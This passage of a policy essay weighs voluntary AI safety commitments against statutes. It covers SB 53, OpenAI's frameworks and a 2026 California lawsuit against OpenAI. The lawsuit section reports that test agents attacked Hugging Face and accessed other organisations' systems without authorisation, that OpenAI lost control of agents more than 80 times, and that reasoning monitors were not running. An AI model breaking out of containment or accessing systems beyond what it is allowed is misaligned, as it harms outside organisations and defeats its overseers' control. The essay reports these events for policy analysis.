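An early dispute showed how such a law might work. In February 2026 a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in violation of the company's own safety commitments. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was confident it had complied.

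The law gives companies a reason to promise less, because the state can punish them for breaking any promise they make. In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework, written to meet SB 53 and the EU's code of practice, alongside its older Preparedness Framework. Not For Private Gain compared the two and found the new one narrower.

| Subject | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
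|---|---|---|
| Model reaches a critical level of capability | Stop further development | No such commitment |
| Outside evaluators | OpenAI works with them | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" |
| Models used only inside OpenAI | Covered | Largely not covered |

The older framework remained in effect, and OpenAI paused some training in August when a model approached the critical level. But the law exposes the company to penalties for breaking the narrower document. A legislature could prevent this by setting minimum contents for every framework, but it would have to decide what those should be.

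In an August 2025 letter, OpenAI (2025) had instead encouraged California to treat developers as compliant if they signed the EU's code or made a safety agreement with a federal agency such as CAISI. That would spare companies from meeting overlapping rules, but it would also let a signature count as compliance when it shows only that a company has agreed to a text.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but the duties it covers are mandatory under the EU's AI Act. A developer can sign the code to help show that it meets those duties. A company that refuses, as Meta did in 2025, has to show this in some other way. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a large company that is a much stronger incentive than California's $1 million fine.

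Governments can also use procurement. If an agency makes outside testing a condition of buying a model, the developer's promise becomes part of a contract, and the agency can withhold payment or cancel if the developer breaks it. This requires no new statute, but it covers only the models the government buys, and an agency that relies on a model may not want to cancel.

California's attorney general similarly used his approval of a business transaction in October 2025, when he agreed not to object to OpenAI's restructuring in return for commitments from the company. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) has the title of a non-binding document, but disputes under it go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and it can end only if both sides agree in writing. It confirms that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, even of a model that the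 company's own risk thresholds would allow. On safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

Even these terms depend on someone checking that they are met. The memorandum gave OpenAI a year to appoint a second director who would serve only on the nonprofit's board. In September 2026, with about two months left, Not For Private Gain reported that OpenAI had not yet done so.

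### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

A company can also become liable if it misleads people about whether it is keeping a voluntary promise. On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents. The opening page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and a section of its civil code on public nuisance, but not SB 53 or the memorandum on OpenAI's restructuring.

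The state alleges under the Unfair Competition Law that OpenAI misled customers and the public by saying it tested models in secure environments with robust monitoring. It also alleges that OpenAI did not follow its own internal policies. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the same claim covers the agents' unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

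This law covers companies' claims about what they do better than their statements about what they intend. If a company says it monitors every test and does not, its statement is false, even if it had no duty to monitor. If it says it intends to pause at a certain threshold and later announces that it has changed its mind, it may not have deceived anyone. Companies could respond to the law by saying less about their safety measures, just as SB 53 may encourage them to write narrower frameworks.

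The nuisance claim does not depend on what OpenAI told anyone, so a developer that had made no promises could face the same claim. A public nuisance affects a community or a considerable number of people, and California argues that the danger from unsafe testing outweighs its social value. But the court would have to apply an old legal idea to a new kind of harm, so the result is hard to predict.

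The opening page doesn't mention SB 53, even though that law was written for frontier developers. This is possibly because experimental models carried out the attack during testing, and OpenAI's framework for SB 53 largely covers models it has released. The state may also have found deception easier to prove. SB 53 could still become relevant, because an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law can include a breach of another statute.

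OpenAI and the state disagree about whether this was a failure of will or of capacity. In its complaint, the state blames a culture that put growth ahead of safety. OpenAI's spokesperson told NPR (*California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026) that the lawsuit appeared to single the company out for a problem that every major AI lab had identified.

There is evidence for both views. Anthropic's and Meta's models had also broken into outside systems, and OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. This suggests that developers do not yet know how to contain their models reliably. But according to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity to the evaluation two weeks before the attack and advised that it did not need to be stopped. OpenAI also acknowledged that its existing monitors of the models' written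 reasoning had not been running on those tests, so a lack of technology does not explain that part of the failure.

The fines would be small if the court counted violations narrowly. The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court found one violation by each of the two named defendants for each of 80 incidents, the total would be:

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

A court could reach a much larger figure by counting misled customers instead of incidents. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that it is also seeking a court order to change OpenAI's business practices. That order could matter more than any fine, because OpenAI can revise a framework on its own but not a court order.

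No court had ruled on the allegations when the state filed the suit, and a case like this can take years. Other states have brought cases about different harms. In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, the Florida Attorney General accuses OpenAI of hiding ChatGPT's risks from the public. By November at least eight states were suing over ChatGPT.

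### Voluntary measures first or statute first

The best argument for starting with voluntary measures is that nobody yet knows enough to write good rules. AI institutes are still comparing their test methods, and a statute that required one method might lock in a bad test. Companies and evaluators can change a voluntary procedure in weeks, whereas NHTSA's braking rule came more than two years after Congress asked for it and will not take effect before 2029. Legal requirements can also go unmet, as when federal agencies missed all four deadlines in the AI in Government Act.

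Governor Gavin Newsom made part of this argument when he vetoed SB 1047, a stricter California bill that would have created a state board to oversee frontier models. An analysis for the California State Assembly quotes him as saying that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but that he would not accept a solution without an empirical analysis of where AI was heading. Voluntary testing can supply that evidence if companies let evaluators publish what they find.

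Those who want statutes first can point to the promises that companies have dropped. Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause largely because its competitors might not pause too. A law that bound all of them would remove that objection where it applied, would not raise the same problem under competition law, and would also cover companies that refuse to sign anything. Voluntary promises may also delay regulation by making it seem less urgent, as they may have done with automatic braking.

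A regulator with legal power can also act before a court has decided who was at fault. In November 2026 California's motor vehicle department ordered Waymo to take its driverless cars off the state's freeways immediately. Lansing reports that Waymo took its cars off highways in its other markets too in response. Waymo needs regulators' goodwill to expand, and a developer that needed permission to release each model would be in a similar position. Under deception law, by contrast, California could sue only after OpenAI's agents had attacked other companies.

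The case for legislating now is strongest for duties that companies already know how to carry out, such as reporting incidents and giving evaluators the right to publish. Legislators can define those duties without settling how to measure dangerous capabilities, and companies gain little from experimenting with them. The case for voluntary work is better for test methods, which are still changing.

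Promises to pause are the hardest to keep, because a company loses most by keeping one when its rivals do not. A rule that applies to every company would therefore be more valuable here, but legislators would need a threshold for pausing that evaluators could apply consistently, and the companies' own frameworks do not yet contain one. Until such a threshold exists, legislators could require developers to give notice before weakening a pledge to pause, as OpenAI must already do before making material changes to its safety committee's authority.
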